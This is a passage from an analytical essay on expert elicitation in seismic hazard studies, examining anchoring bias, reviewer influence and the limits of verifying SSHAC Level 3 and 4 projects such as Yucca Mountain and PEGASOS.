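Allen and colleagues recommend that future assessments bring experts back to review the consequences of their choices. But they warn that experts "may prejudice their responses to achieve specific outcomes", and suggest a carefully structured and transparent process to limit this. The risk would have been considerable in 2018, because the results challenged long-held ideas about Australia's seismic hazard. An expert who learned that the provisional hazard was 72% below the code might have found a real error, or might have changed their answers to bring the result closer to the familiar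 figure.

The building code committee kept the familiar design levels from the early 1990s and added a minimum of 0.08 g, out of concern that lower values might not protect lives. This was a decision about how much safety to require, which a committee can properly make after seeing the hazard. An evaluator who raised a weight for the same reason would be mixing a safety margin into an estimate.

### The practitioners' verdict

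Hanks and colleagues reviewed the experience of Level 3 and 4 studies in three workshops, each with about 40 participants. They concluded that experts do not give in to a single point of view unless they have very good reason. Experts could in principle have given in without good reason, but they wrote that this "has not occurred in practice" and that experts therefore need little protection from review panels and observers.

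The people who reached this verdict had first-hand knowledge of the projects, but they were also judging their own work. According to a biography published by EPRI, one of the five authors, Kevin Coppersmith, was the facilitator for the earthquake-source studies at both Yucca Mountain and PEGASOS. He and another author, David Boore, had also served on the committee that designed the SSHAC process.

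A more serious problem is that experts in the largest projects already had some of the protection that Hanks and colleagues consider unnecessary. At Yucca Mountain and in PEGASOS, reviewers and regulators could not join the workshop discussions. They gave their comments to the facilitator at the end of each day, and the facilitator raised any technical points with the experts. Hanks and colleagues describe this as shielding the experts from undue influence. If the experts did remain independent, this arrangement may be one reason why.

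#### What participants could have noticed

People at a workshop can see an expert give way to a forceful colleague, and participants in the 2008 review raised concerns about this kind of influence. Bommer said that certain difficult personalities "could have completely sabotaged" PEGASOS, and another participant warned that old rivalries could distort expert opinion in small countries. A third complained that experts in the process were rewarded for adding branches to their logic trees and harassed if they had few.

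Anchoring on a hazard value would look different. An evaluator who made only half the needed adjustment to a weight would still have moved it in the right direction and given a sound reason, so nobody in the room would have noticed that the adjustment was too small.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much the participants' verdict should count. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% probability that evaluators anchored moderately on hazard values. If participants would report no problem 95% of the time without anchoring and 85% of the time with it, their report lowers that probability only to about 47%. Open pressure from reviewers would be much harder to miss. If participants would report no problem only 20% of the time under such pressure, the same report lowers its probability from 50% to about 17%. These percentages are invented, but the verdict is clearly stronger evidence against open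 pressure than against unconscious bias.

The practitioners also disagreed about anchoring more than the verdict suggests. Notes from the first workshop include warnings that early pilot studies, sample logic trees and preparatory work by the facilitators could anchor the experts. Norman Abrahamson, another of the five authors, thought anchoring mattered less in hazard studies because experts spend so much time learning. But he also asked whether projects should accept some anchoring to get experts to focus on what matters most, a reasonable question that presupposes anchoring can occur.

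### Why a study cannot verify itself

No study can prove it has captured the full range of technically defensible views, because there is no list of those views to check it against. SSHAC tried out its approach in workshops before publishing it, but such trials can show whether experts can follow a procedure, not whether it leads them to the right distribution.

Verification would require repeating the study with different experts and, Hanks and colleagues add, perhaps different facilitators. The National Academies panel that reviewed the 1997 report considered the report's most important message to be that a careful choice of experts and skilful facilitation can improve a study. If so, the result may depend partly on who leads the discussions, which is a reason to change the facilitators too.

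Cost is one obstacle to having a second team repeat a study. The Level 4 projects took three to four years each, and EPRI chose Level 3 for a 2004 ground-motion study partly to avoid the expense of Level 4. Few sponsors would pay for the same study twice. Qualified people are also scarce. Hanks and colleagues count only five or six acknowledged leaders in ground motion in the United States, and say that the same people had appeared in one major study after another for 20 years. A second team would either include some of these people or have less expertise, so a different result could be hard to interpret.

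Even two equally good teams would reveal only part of the error. Suppose the true value is $T$, both teams share an error $c$, and each also has an error of its own, $e_1$ or $e_2$. The difference between their estimates is

$$(T + c + e_1) - (T + c + e_2) = e_1 - e_2.$$

Comparing two teams' results does not reveal an error that both share. If both teams drifted towards the same earlier hazard study, or used the same faulty earthquake catalogue, they could agree closely and both be wrong. Parallel studies are therefore better at exposing the influence of a particular team than the influence of a number that everyone in the field knows.

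Each Level 4 study already has several evaluators, but they share a database, workshops and a facilitator, so their work does not amount to parallel studies. It could still provide a cheaper check. Hanks and colleagues expect evaluators to widen their initial distributions as they learn about one another's views. Anchoring on a shared hazard value would tend to narrow the distributions and pull them together. Comparing preliminary and final models from a few Level 4 projects could show whether widening or narrowing was more common, although learning and anchoring could both affect the same project. This comparison would be possible only if the projects kept their preliminary models.
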